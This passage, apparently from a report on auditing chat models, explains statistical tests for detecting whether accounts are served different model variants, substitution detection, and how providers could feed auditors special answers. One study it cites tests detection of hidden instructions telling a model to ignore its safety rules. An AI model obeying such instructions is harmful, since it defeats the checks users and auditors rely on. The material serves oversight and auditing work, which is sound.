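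An auditor can sample separately from each group that matters, but this soon requires many accounts. Four countries, two subscription types, and old and new accounts make 16 groups. For a 95% chance of finding a variant served to 5% of a group, she needs 59 accounts in that group, or 944 across all 16. Few auditors can run that many, so it is more honest to test two or three groups and name them in the findings than to describe the result as the behaviour of "ChatGPT".

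Timing and subject matter also limit a sample. An auditor who starts on Friday will miss a test that runs from Tuesday to Thursday, and harmless questions will not trigger safety routing. The provider could also manually keep known auditors on the standard product, and a cluster of new accounts asking the same 200 questions is easy to spot. Recruited users are harder to single out because their accounts have ordinary histories, with only 13 unusual questions among them.

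## Testing whether two accounts are served the same model

Suppose the auditor asks the same medical question on two of her ChatGPT accounts and gets a refusal on one and an answer on the other. The accounts may have different variants. The difference could also be chance, because a chat model picks its words partly at random, and she might have gotten an answer on the first account if she had asked again. She needs to know whether the two accounts' responses come from the same distribution, meaning that any given response is equally likely on either account.

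To test whether two accounts are served the same model, a tester sends the same list of questions to both accounts several times, measures how far apart the two sets of answers are, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. This is a two-sample test, and it does not require knowing which model either account has.

### Comparing refusal rates

The easiest thing to compare is a count. Suppose account A refuses 24 of 200 requests (12%) and account B refuses 36 of 200 (18%). (The numbers in this example are invented.) If both accounts really refuse at the combined rate of 15%, the standard error of the gap between them is

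√(0.15 × 0.85 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.036,

or 3.6 percentage points. The observed gap of 6 points is about 1.7 standard errors, so *z* = 1.7. Two identical accounts would differ by at least this much about 9% of the time, and the usual standard is 5%, which corresponds to a *z* of 1.96. The result is inconclusive. It is not evidence that the accounts are alike either, since the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −1 to 13 points.

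The auditor probably asked too few questions. If the true rates are 12% and 18%, a test with 200 answers per account has only a 39% chance of detecting the difference. This chance is the test's power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The number of answers she needs from each account is then

*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.15 × 0.85) + 0.84 × √(0.12 × 0.88 + 0.18 × 0.82)]² / 0.06²,

which comes to about 550.

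The auditor may need fewer requests if she compares the accounts question by question. Suppose each account's 200 requests were 20 questions asked ten times each. Both accounts answer 16 of the questions every time. On the other four, A refuses 24 times out of 40 and B refuses 36 times out of 40. The totals are the same as before, but the gap is now 30 points on the questions where refusals occur, and *z* rises to 3.1. Chance would produce a gap that large about once in 500 tests. A question-by-question test gives no weight to the other 16 questions because their answers never vary, so the auditor does not have to pick out the four after seeing the results, which would bias the test.

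The best questions are therefore those on which the model's responses are most evenly split. If a variant slightly raises the odds of a refusal, detecting the change takes about a fifth as many answers with a question the model refuses half the time as with one it refuses 5% of the time.

### A baseline from one account

These calculations assume that nothing except the variant makes answers from one account resemble each other, which is rarely true. Earlier questions in a conversation can influence later answers. If the auditor tests account A on Monday and account B on Tuesday, different machines may handle the requests, or the provider may change something overnight, so she can't tell whether a difference in the answers comes from the accounts or the days.

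She should therefore run several separate sessions on each account, alternating between the two, and find out how much one account varies by itself. Suppose the 200 requests to each account came in five sessions of 40, with these numbers of refusals:

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 24 |
| Account B | 6 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 36 |

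Account A's own sessions range from 3 refusals to 8, so a gap between the accounts is less surprising than it looked. A permutation test measures how surprising it is. If the accounts are alike, the labels A and B are arbitrary, and every division of the ten sessions into two groups of five was equally likely. Of the 252 possible divisions, 42 produce a gap of at least 12 refusals. The *p*-value, the probability of so large a gap if the accounts are alike, is therefore 42/252, or 17%, compared with 9% in the simpler test.

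The number of sessions also limits what the test can show. With three sessions per account, there are only 20 ways to divide the six sessions equally between two groups, and each has a mirror image with the same gap, so the *p*-value can't fall below 2/20, or 10%. Four sessions per account lower the minimum to 2.9%, and five lower it to 0.8%. An auditor who sends each account 1,000 questions in a single session has no baseline, because there is no second session from the same account to compare it with.

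She can check her procedure by running it on account A alone, with half the sessions labelled as if they came from another account. If it often finds a difference between the two halves, the procedure is faulty.

### Comparing whole answers

Two variants might refuse equally often and still differ in tone, length or accuracy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared the full text of answers with a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. In plain terms,

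MMD = (average similarity between two answers from A) + (average similarity between two answers from B) − 2 × (average similarity between an answer from A and one from B).

The calculation compares only answers to the same question. Gao and colleagues tried several measures of similarity. The best was one of the crudest, which counts the positions where two texts have the same character or token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose two answers from account A match at 14 positions on average, two from account B at 15, and one from each at 11. The MMD is 14 + 15 − 2 × 11 = 7. If the accounts were alike, all three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

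A permutation test then shows whether an MMD of 7 is larger than chance would usually produce. The auditor shuffles the answers between the accounts, keeping each with its question, and recalculates the MMD. She repeats this, say, 1,000 times. If 12 of the shuffles give an MMD of 7 or more, the *p*-value is about 1.2%. If sessions differ from one another, she should shuffle whole sessions, as with the refusals.

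Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. With 25 short extracts from Wikipedia and ten continuations of each, the test had a median power of 77% against quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money, and watermarking, which leaves a hidden statistical pattern in the text. These changes were harder to detect when comparing characters instead of tokens, as the auditor of a chat app must. The test still distinguished every pair of different models except some from Meta's Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

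In the summer of 2024 the researchers tested 31 endpoints (each is one model as served by one company) at nine companies that host Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

Comparing texts position by position can make a small formatting difference look like a different model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that the MMD test flagged a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face in every trial. The host's software was dropping the space at the start of each answer, which moved every character one place to the left. With the space restored, the test flagged the model in 21% of trials. Someone copying answers from two chat apps by hand could easily introduce a similar difference.

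The auditor also cannot tell from a large MMD whether one account is getting worse answers. On a set of programming problems, differences in MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two versions. If she is concerned about dangerous advice, she should count how often each account receives it, and use the MMD to look for differences she did not think to count.

### Comparing 20 accounts

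Twenty accounts make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. If all the accounts have the same variant and the auditor tests every pair at the 5% level, she should expect 0.05 × 190 = 9.5 false alarms. These alarms will tend to cluster, because an account that gets unusual answers by chance looks different from all 19 others. Five alarms about the same account are therefore much weaker evidence than five independent ones.

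The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. A pair then counts as different only if its *p*-value is below 0.026%, or its *z* is above 3.65. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it greatly reduces the test's power. In the refusal example, two accounts with 200 answers each would have to differ by 13 points instead of 7. The auditor would need about 1,400 answers per account to have an 80% chance of distinguishing refusal rates of 12% and 18%.

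Comparing each account with the other 19 combined takes only 20 tests, so the threshold for *z* falls to about 3.0. The combined group also has so many answers that it adds little noise. A gap of 8 points is then enough. This works well if one or two accounts have an unusual variant, but badly if the provider has split accounts evenly, because the combined group is then a mixture. For an even split, it would be better to run a single test of whether the 20 refusal rates vary more than chance allows.

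The auditor can use the first round of testing to pick out the one or two accounts that stand out. She then collects new answers from those accounts and tests only them, at the ordinary 5% significance level.

### Tests that need a copy of the model

Most of the published tests are designed for customers who pay a hosting company for an open-weight model and suspect that the company is serving something cheaper. These customers can download the real model, run it themselves and compare. An auditor of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini has no reference copy to compare against.

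With Zhu and colleagues' rank test, a customer who has her own copy of a model can use it as a reference to check whether a hosting company is serving the same model. For each of 100 prompts, she takes one answer from the company and 100 from her copy. She scores each answer by how high its words rank in her copy's list of likely next words, then notes where the company's answer falls among the other 100. If the models are the same, the company's answer is equally likely to fall at any position, so its positions over the 100 prompts should be spread evenly. The standard Cramér–von Mises test measures how far they depart from an even spread.

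Zhu and colleagues averaged the rank test's detection rate over every level of substitution, from no altered answers to all of them. The average was 86% to 90% when hidden instructions told a model to ignore its safety rules, and 39% to 64% when a model was heavily compressed, to 4 bits per weight. For two of the three models compressed to 8 bits, it was about 5%, no better than the test's false alarm rate.

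The MMD test, which needs no copy of the model, still detected the hidden instructions 75% to 82% of the time. That is encouraging for an auditor comparing two accounts, because a provider can easily vary the system prompt. However, the instructions in this experiment were extreme, and instructions to give slightly warmer replies would be harder to detect.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested two shortcuts that failed. The first was asking models to identify themselves. They usually named their family and developer, but they gave reliable answers about their size or precision less than 5% of the time, and a one-line system prompt led other companies' models to claim to be Llama. The second was training classifiers to distinguish a model's writing from that of its compressed version. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance.

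### When only some answers are altered

An A/B test normally gives an account the same variant every time. A router or a faulty server may instead affect only some of an account's answers, which is much harder to detect. Let *s* be the share of account B's answers that come from another model. The gap in refusal rates shrinks in proportion to *s*, so the number of answers the auditor needs grows roughly as 1/*s*². If 10% of B's answers come from the other model, the auditor needs about 100 times as many answers as if all of them did. The MMD shrinks to *s*² times its full value, so it falls to 4% of that value when the share is 20%.

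Cai and colleagues mixed answers from large Llama models with answers from their compressed versions. When the compressed versions supplied 20% of the answers, the MMD test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false alarm rate.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, avoided the averaging. Their method, published in October 2026, looks for individual answers that the advertised model would have been unlikely to write:

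1. Run a copy of the advertised model over each answer and measure how improbable the words are, compared with a typical answer from that model.
2. Adjust for the hosting company's settings. Honest companies choose different values for temperature and other options, and these shift all the answers together. The method finds the one temperature at which the batch as a whole looks typical.
3. Count the answers that are still more than three standard deviations from typical.
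4. Raise an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold set in advance, which the researchers chose by running the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings.

With 200 requests and 10% of answers replaced, the method had at least 69% power in 13 of 16 trials. On 26 endpoints that the researchers judged honest, its false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The MMD and rank tests, which the researchers adapted to allow for the same range of settings, detected nothing at the 10% level.

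In one trial, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform with ordinary settings. The detection rate never rose above 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. This matters for A/B tests because their variants are often closely related too.

API-TAIL also needs the advertised model's weights, so it can't help with a closed app. But an auditor comparing two accounts can set a lower threshold than the hosting company's customer can. The customer has to tolerate every setting an honest company might choose, while the auditor wants to detect any difference between the accounts, including a change of settings.

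### Comparing a model with its own past

The reference can also be the same endpoint at an earlier date. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts on which two words are almost exactly tied as the most likely first word of the model's answer. They set the temperature to zero, so the model always picks the most likely word. Most prompts then get the same first word every time, even after a small change to the model. When two words are tied, however, tiny numerical variations decide between them, and both appear across repeated requests. A small change to the weights breaks the tie, and only one word then appears.

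The researchers found these prompts by sending each of thousands of very short inputs three times and keeping those that produced more than one answer. Between 73% and 78% of 131 endpoints had at least one such prompt, depending on how thorough the search was. Sending five such prompts three times each, every hour for a year, would cost about $2.20 at GPT-4.1's prices. In tests on altered open models, the method scored a changed model higher than an unchanged one 90% of the time.

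Chauvin and colleagues then watched 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, a redirection of requests from one Mistral model to another. An earlier study, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), used the probabilities that some APIs report for each word to follow 189 endpoints for more than four months, and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. When the researchers asked about suspected changes, the hosting companies Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details.

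Chat apps offer neither a temperature setting nor word probabilities, so these methods cannot be used there directly. The auditor can still adapt them by finding questions on which an account's answers split about evenly and repeating those questions every week. If the split changes on account A but not on account B, she has better evidence of a difference than she would from a single comparison.

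| Test | What it compares the answers with | Usable between two accounts in a closed app? | If only some answers are altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rates | Any second set of answers | Yes | Needs about 100 times as many answers at 10% |
| MMD (Gao and colleagues) | Any second set of answers | Yes | About chance level at 20% in Cai and colleagues' trial |
| Rank test (Zhu and colleagues) | A copy of the true model | No | Detected nothing at 10% in Mei and colleagues' trials |
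| API-TAIL | A copy of the true model | No | Usually detects 10% |
| Tied first words (Chauvin and colleagues) | The same endpoint's earlier answers | No, but the idea can be adapted | Probably weak, as each check uses only 15 answers |

None of these tests identifies the cause of a difference. *You've Changed* (2025), for instance, presents a method for detecting that a model has changed from the text it produces, but states that the method cannot determine why an application's behaviour changed.

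### If the provider could recognise the auditor

All these tests assume that the provider treats the auditor's accounts like any others. If it gave them special answers, those answers might match perfectly across the accounts, and the auditor would still learn nothing about the version the public uses.

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues proved in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023, since revised) that an auditor with only one source of answers cannot detect manipulation, however many questions she asks. Suppose the provider controls everything the auditor sees and knows what she is measuring. If no possible set of answers would pass her audit, even an honest provider would fail, so the audit is useless. If some set would pass, a dishonest provider can return that set. No statistical test can then detect the manipulation, because the answers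 are identical to those an honest provider might have sent.

The auditor needs a second source that the provider does not control, but that source can be imperfect. In a simulated audit, the provider's system predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 and strongly favoured men. The provider gave the auditor altered answers that made the system look fair. She checked 127 of her 750 queries against the version that the public used, matching the two sources by guessing people's gender from their first names. The guesses were right 94.2% of the time, and she caught the manipulation 70% of the time.

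The method works because the auditor knows how much disagreement to expect from an honest provider. If the matching is wrong 5.8% of the time, 127 checks should produce about seven mismatches, and 20 mismatches would be very hard to explain by chance. But this error rate must come from independent data. The researchers proved that if the provider can influence it, the provider can claim enough error to cover any manipulation.

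For a chat product, one source could be the access a provider gives official testers, and the other could be recruited users' accounts. Two accounts opened by the auditor do not count as separate sources if the provider could know that both are hers. The simulated system gave a fixed yes or no to each query, but a chat model usually answers the same query differently each time, even when the provider is honest, so the auditor would have to compare distributions instead of counting mismatches. The app and the API can also differ for innocent reasons, as Jennifer Wang and colleagues found, so the auditor would need to measure that difference first.

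An auditor can also test a provider on examples she has collected herself and knows the answers to, an approach Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) studied in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*. If the provider's replies are much less accurate than a competent system's should be, she has reason to suspect manipulation. This works only if the examples stay secret, because a provider that knew what answers she expected could choose replies that looked both fair and accurate. Published benchmarks therefore don't offer this protection. The method suits an audit of factual accuracy, but it is less useful for judging tone or flattery, where there is often no agreed right answer.

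### Audits that hide which answers count

In August 2026, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, proposed an audit in which the provider never learns which of its answers the auditor reads:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of questions.
2. The provider answers all of them and commits to the answers with a cryptographic code, so that it can't change them later.
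3. The auditor retrieves a random sample through private information retrieval, a technique that lets someone fetch an entry from a database without revealing which one.
4. She scores the sample. It includes a few questions whose true answers she already has from an independent source, and if the provider has altered any of those, she has caught it.

Suppose an audit uses 400 questions to compare the rates of favourable decisions for two equal groups, and the provider exceeds the permitted gap by one percentage point. In an ordinary audit, altering two answers could be enough to turn the fail into a pass. If the auditor has five check questions, each with an 80% chance of going unnoticed by the provider, the researchers' formulas give her a 2% chance of detecting the alteration. If the 400 questions are hidden in a set of 2,000, the formulas show that a provider that wants a 95% chance of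 passing would alter about 220 answers, and the auditor would have a 37% chance of catching it.

The 37% figure is less certain than it appears, because the theorem shows only that altering 220 answers is enough for the provider to pass, and fewer might also be enough. Most of the 220 are a safety margin against an unlucky sample. A provider willing to accept a 50% chance of passing would need to alter only about ten answers, which is the same proportion as in the ordinary audit and just as hard to detect. The method therefore works best against a provider that needs to be nearly certain of passing.

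In the researchers' experiments on credit, criminal justice and hate-speech data, hiding the sample often roughly doubled the chance of detection. On the hate-speech data, where the smaller group made up 8% of the examples, the chance stayed very low even with 50 check questions.

The method also requires the provider's participation, so it suits a regulator with the power to compel it. The provider still knows it is being audited and could give special answers to the whole set. Only the check questions guard against that, so the auditor needs independent data here too. Godinot and colleagues demonstrated the method on systems that give yes-or-no decisions, but nobody has yet shown that it works for long chat replies that vary from one run to the next.

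Cai and colleagues discuss another form of cooperation, in which the provider runs the model on secure hardware that certifies which weights and software are in use. In their trial with 64 simultaneous requests, running the model this way reduced output by less than 3%. For A/B tests, the provider's record of which account got which variant would be more direct evidence, if the auditor could obtain it.

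### Accidental and intended differences

A small *p*-value doesn't reveal whether a difference is a mistake, an experiment or a deception. Several documented differences in chat models were accidents. Chauvin and colleagues recount that infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them, and at the worst point affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An outside tester would have seen normal answers mixed with bad ones, much as if someone were secretly substituting a cheaper model. The researchers attribute three incidents that year, in which system prompts for xAI's chatbot Grok were altered, to rogue employees or bad updates. The employees made their changes deliberately, but apparently without the company's approval.

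Other differences, such as those created by A/B tests, are deliberate but not aimed at auditors. Mei and colleagues cite 2026 research documenting that some companies that resell access to models made deceptive claims about which model they served. This deception was deliberate, but it came from intermediaries and was directed at ordinary customers.

Special treatment of overseers has been documented on other kinds of platform. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta removed scam advertisements that Japanese regulators' searches would have found, instead of filtering out scams systematically. Researchers have also found discrepancies between TikTok's official research interface and its public app, though these alone do not establish intent.

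None of the studies discussed here documents a chat model provider deliberately giving auditors a different version. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because an audit with a single source could not have detected it. A better test would put the same questions, on the same days, to accounts that the provider knows belong to auditors and to accounts of recruited users. Both groups should have the same subscriptions and accounts of similar age, and should use temporary chats without personalisation. The permutation test would then shuffle whole accounts between the groups, because it is testing whether being known to the provider makes a difference.

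## Tying a result to a version so that it can be repeated

An auditor finds that ChatGPT refuses a reasonable medical question. A colleague who repeats the test a month later from another account gets a full answer. They may both have tested correctly. The model's answers may vary randomly, OpenAI may have changed the product during the month, or the two accounts may have had different variants all along. Asking the question many times deals with the randomness, but it can't separate a change over time from a difference between accounts. The auditor can only do that if she knows which version she tested or has tested both accounts on both dates.

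### What a fixed seed does

Developers who want repeatable answers usually start by controlling randomness. They can set the temperature to zero, which removes the random choice of words, or fix the seed, the number that determines the random draws. Either setting should produce the same answer twice if everything else stays the same.

Fixing sampling settings such as the seed often fails to reproduce an output, even on an unchanged model, because tiny numerical variations still decide between tied words. These variations can come from how the server groups requests, and once one word differs, every later word may differ too. A seed also doesn't fix the model version, so someone who uses the same seed in March and June may be repeating the random draws on two different models. Two accounts assigned different variants would get different outputs with any seed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and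 Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes these controls from reproducible replay, which requires the same version to remain available.

Auditors also have less and less access to these settings. Chat apps do not offer them, and according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature even through the API. Auditors therefore can't remove the randomness and have to measure it.

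With too few repetitions, normal randomness can look like a change to the system. For a small study, *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave 25 programming prompts to several Claude models through the web interface, three to five times each. Claude Sonnet 4's code for one database task passed every test, but code it wrote the next day failed a test for safe encoding. The researchers thought this suggested an unannounced change in Anthropic's infrastructure, though they list normal randomness among the possible causes of such drift. Randomness alone is enough to explain the result. If the model writes faulty code one time in five, the chance of three clean runs on one day and at least one failure in three runs the next is 0.8³ × (1 − 0.8³), or 25%.

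*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) argues that claims of drift, like comparisons between accounts, need to be measured against the gap between two samples from one unchanged model. Kaplan found few precedents. The closest was a 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which reported that answers from the same version disagreed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

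### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

For that study, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June snapshots of both models on eight tasks, at a temperature of 0.1. One task was to decide whether a number is prime. Another was to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval. (A number is happy if replacing it with the sum of its squared digits, again and again, eventually gives 1.)

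| Accuracy | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Happy numbers | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |

On the happy number questions, 67.6% of GPT-4's final answers changed between the two versions, far more than if one version had simply been inconsistent with itself a few per cent of the time. Much of the change came from how the models responded to an instruction to think step by step. On the prime number questions, GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to about four in June. The June version skipped the steps and called nearly every number composite. Half of the 1,000 numbers were composite, so it was right about half the time.

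Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less intelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a change in behaviour is not a loss of capability. A model gets its capabilities mainly from a long and expensive first stage of training, while providers regularly adjust its behaviour through cheaper fine-tuning. The first version of the study had used 500 numbers, all of them prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", a change that looks like a collapse in mathematical skill if the test includes only primes. The programming task had a similar flaw, because the researchers counted code as a success only if it ran exactly as the model returned it. The June version added text around the code, so it failed even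 when the code was correct.

Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers, which produced the figures in the table. The choice of composite numbers probably explains most of the disagreement between the March version's 84.0% and Narayanan and Kapoor's judgment that all four models were about equally bad at the task. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5. Labeling every number with one of those endings "composite" and every other number "prime" would score 83.7% on average. GPT-4 may not have worked this way, but its score is no evidence that it could do much more.

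James Zou, who co-wrote the study, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were improving or declining. A change in behaviour matters to an auditor even if the model keeps the capability, because people whose prompts worked in March got wrong answers in June. She can report that change from one set of prompts, but she would need to try other ways of asking before she reported a lost ability.

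Narayanan and Kapoor could check the study because its authors had published their prompts and answers and OpenAI still offered both snapshots. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down the March snapshot of GPT-4 on 26 March 2026 and scheduled the June one for shutdown on 23 October. Anyone who doubts the result today can re-examine the published answers, but probably can't collect new ones.

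### Aliases and dated names

Chen and colleagues compared two snapshots that had their own names. Many developers instead use an alias, so the model can change without any change to their code. OpenAI's alias chat-latest points to the newest model in ChatGPT for paying subscribers. OpenAI released or updated the model behind it on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. The changelog gives these dates but not the snapshots the alias pointed to before and after them. Abraham and Bucknall found from DeepSeek's release notes that the Chinese company kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in 19 months. The 2025 reversal in ChatGPT-5's behaviour that Kirgis and colleagues observed also involved an alias.

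Changes can also happen under a name that looks specific. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later, it fixed a fault that had degraded their understanding of images, kept the same names, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Image evaluations run before the fix reflect the fault. In February, OpenAI changed the software that serves GPT-5.2, which made it about 40% faster, and stated that the model and its weights were unchanged. An auditor who sees answers shift after such a change would need to consider the serving software as well as the weights.

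OpenAI announced these changes with a date and a model name, so an auditor who accurately records when she runs her tests can work out whether each result came before or after each change.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

For *Silent Updates* (August 2026), Abraham and Bucknall examined how far nine providers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) let outsiders tie a result to a model version and repeat it. They answered 29 questions about each company, covering version names, changelogs, links between the chat app and the API, retirement policies, safety evaluations, repeatability and support for outside monitoring. Yes-or-no questions earned 0 or 1 point, numerical questions, such as those about notice periods, earned 0 to 3, and list questions earned a point per item. The maximum total was 37, or 35 for Cohere and AI21, which have no comparable chat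 app.

The researchers used only what an outsider can see: documentation, terms of service and ordinary API responses. Where current pages were not enough, they checked archived copies from one, three, six and twelve months earlier. They linked each score to a passage of evidence in a public file of more than 270 entries. When every provider scored zero on a question, they searched for a counterexample.

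OpenAI scored highest, with 23 points, and Meta lowest, with 8. The average was 16.4. The individual answers are more informative than the totals, because points for publishing a changelog can offset the lack of any way to identify a version.

| What the provider offers | Number of providers |
|---|---|
| Version or date identifiers in its API model names | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
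| A documented way to keep using one exact version | 5 of 9 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names a snapshot outsiders can call | 1 of 9 |
| The snapshot behind its chat app | 0 of 7 |
| A way to match an API answer to the safety evaluation of that version | 0 of 9 |
| A usage policy tied to a particular version | 0 of 9 |

The result for chat apps is the most serious for anyone auditing ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), for instance, gives a family name, "GPT-5.6 Sol", and the date its rollout in ChatGPT began, 9 July. An auditor who saw that name in August could not tell from it which snapshot had answered her. The alias chat-latest comes closer, but it doesn't name a snapshot either, or give any information about the system prompt or the router.

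One person did all the scoring. The second author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the providers independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. The paper also has small slips, such as stating that four providers document changes in behaviour version by version but giving the score as three of nine. The zeros are more reliable than the totals, because the evidence is public and a single counterexample would overturn a zero.

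The zero for matching API answers to evaluations depends on a strict standard, however. Anthropic gives recent models fixed names, and its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. A customer who gets an answer from a model of that name can reasonably connect it to those evaluations. (The exception is some of the dangerous-capability figures, which Anthropic took from the worst result across several internal snapshots.) Abraham and Bucknall still scored Anthropic zero, because the customer cannot verify that the named version produced the answer, or that it ran with the same system prompt and safety classifiers as during evaluation. The finding therefore reflects both that most providers do not state which snapshot they evaluated and that none lets outsiders verify that it is the one in use.

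A low score shows that a provider has not published something, not that it has done anything wrong. Seven of the nine publish serious quantitative evaluations, some of them hundreds of pages long. The paper also proposes triggers that would require a provider to disclose a change.

### GPT-5 and the case of Replicate

GPT-5 is one of the best-documented models in the sample. OpenAI's 40-page safety report on it gives results by category of harm for several variants. The report calls the evaluated systems gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while the API offers a snapshot named gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report doesn't state whether that snapshot is one of the two systems, so an auditor who gets a dangerous answer from it can't tell whether OpenAI's results contradict hers. OpenAI's usage policies apply to the whole service, so she also can't establish which edition governed the evaluated version.

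Abraham and Bucknall found a better arrangement at Replicate, a company that hosts other organisations' models. Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code computed from the deployed files that changes if any of them changes. It also keeps old versions available, so an auditor who records the hash can request the same version later without being sent to a newer one under the old name.

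According to Abraham and Bucknall, the hash lets a researcher verify that the version is identical, bit for bit. That is true only if she trusts Replicate to run the version the hash identifies, since she can't compute the hash from the answers she receives. A hash would still be valuable for a closed model, because a provider could publish one for the version it evaluated without revealing the weights. An inspector with access to the provider's servers could later check that the files in use match the hash, and the provider could not change the published hash afterwards to pass the inspection.

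Replicate shows that identifying versions this way is technically possible. It is easier for a company that hosts fixed packages than for one whose chat app combines a model, a router, classifiers and several running tests. ChatGPT would need a hash, or at least a version number, for each of those parts.

### Two lessons from social media

Auditors of social media have had this problem for longer. For *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues tried to repeat two audits of how TikTok chooses videos, the earlier of which was more than three years old. This took five months and about nine person-months of work. One team's published code lacked essential parts, and the link to the other team's code was dead. The papers also left out details such as how long the automated accounts should watch a video. TikTok had also added many more advertisements and live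 streams, and it changed the structure of its web pages several times during the new study. It banned five of the researchers' accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards.

The results also changed. The earlier audits had found that following a creator influenced recommendations the most, but in early 2025 how long an account watched a video mattered more. TikTok may have changed its algorithm. But when the researchers requested their accounts' data under the GDPR, the likes and follows were missing for most accounts, apparently because TikTok was not recording those made on its website. If so, following may have had little effect in the new audit because TikTok never registered the follows.

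Another comparison is just as uncertain. Two accounts that behaved identically had feeds that were 35% alike in the old audit and about 10% alike in the new one, which Mosnar and colleagues interpret as a large increase in variety. In the location part of their own study, however, control accounts with the same behaviour had feeds that were 25% to 38% alike. With that much variation between identical accounts in a single study, the drop between the audits is hard to attribute to the three years separating them.

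The researchers ran a control account alongside the experimental one in every test. This kept them from mistaking events that affected both accounts, such as a viral video or a new layout, for effects of the experiment. But the result may still not hold for other dates, as a dispute about Facebook shows.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that ran on Facebook from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Some users were randomly assigned a feed in reverse chronological order, while others kept the normal algorithmic feed. People with the chronological feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political polarisation did not change significantly. Many readers took this as evidence that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation.

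Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that the "normal" feed was unusual during those months because Meta had made 63 temporary emergency changes around the presidential election, some of which reduced the visibility of unreliable news. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Using a different Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views in the algorithmic feed that went to untrustworthy news fell by about 24% after election day.

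The random comparison remains valid for the feeds that Facebook served in those three months, because both groups used the site on the same days. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that another ranking system might have given different results. Their main estimate was that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the emergency measures caused the whole 24% fall, the difference without them would have been about 32% if they applied only to the 51 days of the experiment from 3 November onwards, or about 22% if they applied throughout. The calculation is rough, since the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and a surge of election rumours may have hidden part of the fall. It suggests that without the measures the algorithmic feed would still have contained less untrustworthy content, but by a smaller margin.

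Nobody can settle the question by repeating the experiment. Munger observes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Facebook and Instagram are no longer the products they were in 2020. Guess and colleagues had registered their plans in advance, but Meta had no duty to register its changes to the feed. Bagchi and colleagues note that the public still doesn't know when most of the 63 changes took effect.

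### What an auditor should write down

An auditor of a chat app can keep her own record detailed enough to compare with whatever the provider or a court later reveals, even though she can't make the provider keep a public log of its changes.

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Account age, and whether it has chat history or memory | A test may include only older or newer accounts, and memory changes replies |
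| Plan, and whether an organisation owns the account | Providers give different plans different models and can assign variants to whole organisations |
| Region and language | A rollout may cover only some countries |
| App version, device and a picture of the model menu | Two versions of a menu can lead to different models under the same label |
| Displayed model name and reasoning setting | The name at least identifies the family |
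| Time of each message, with the time zone | It places the result before or after an announced change |
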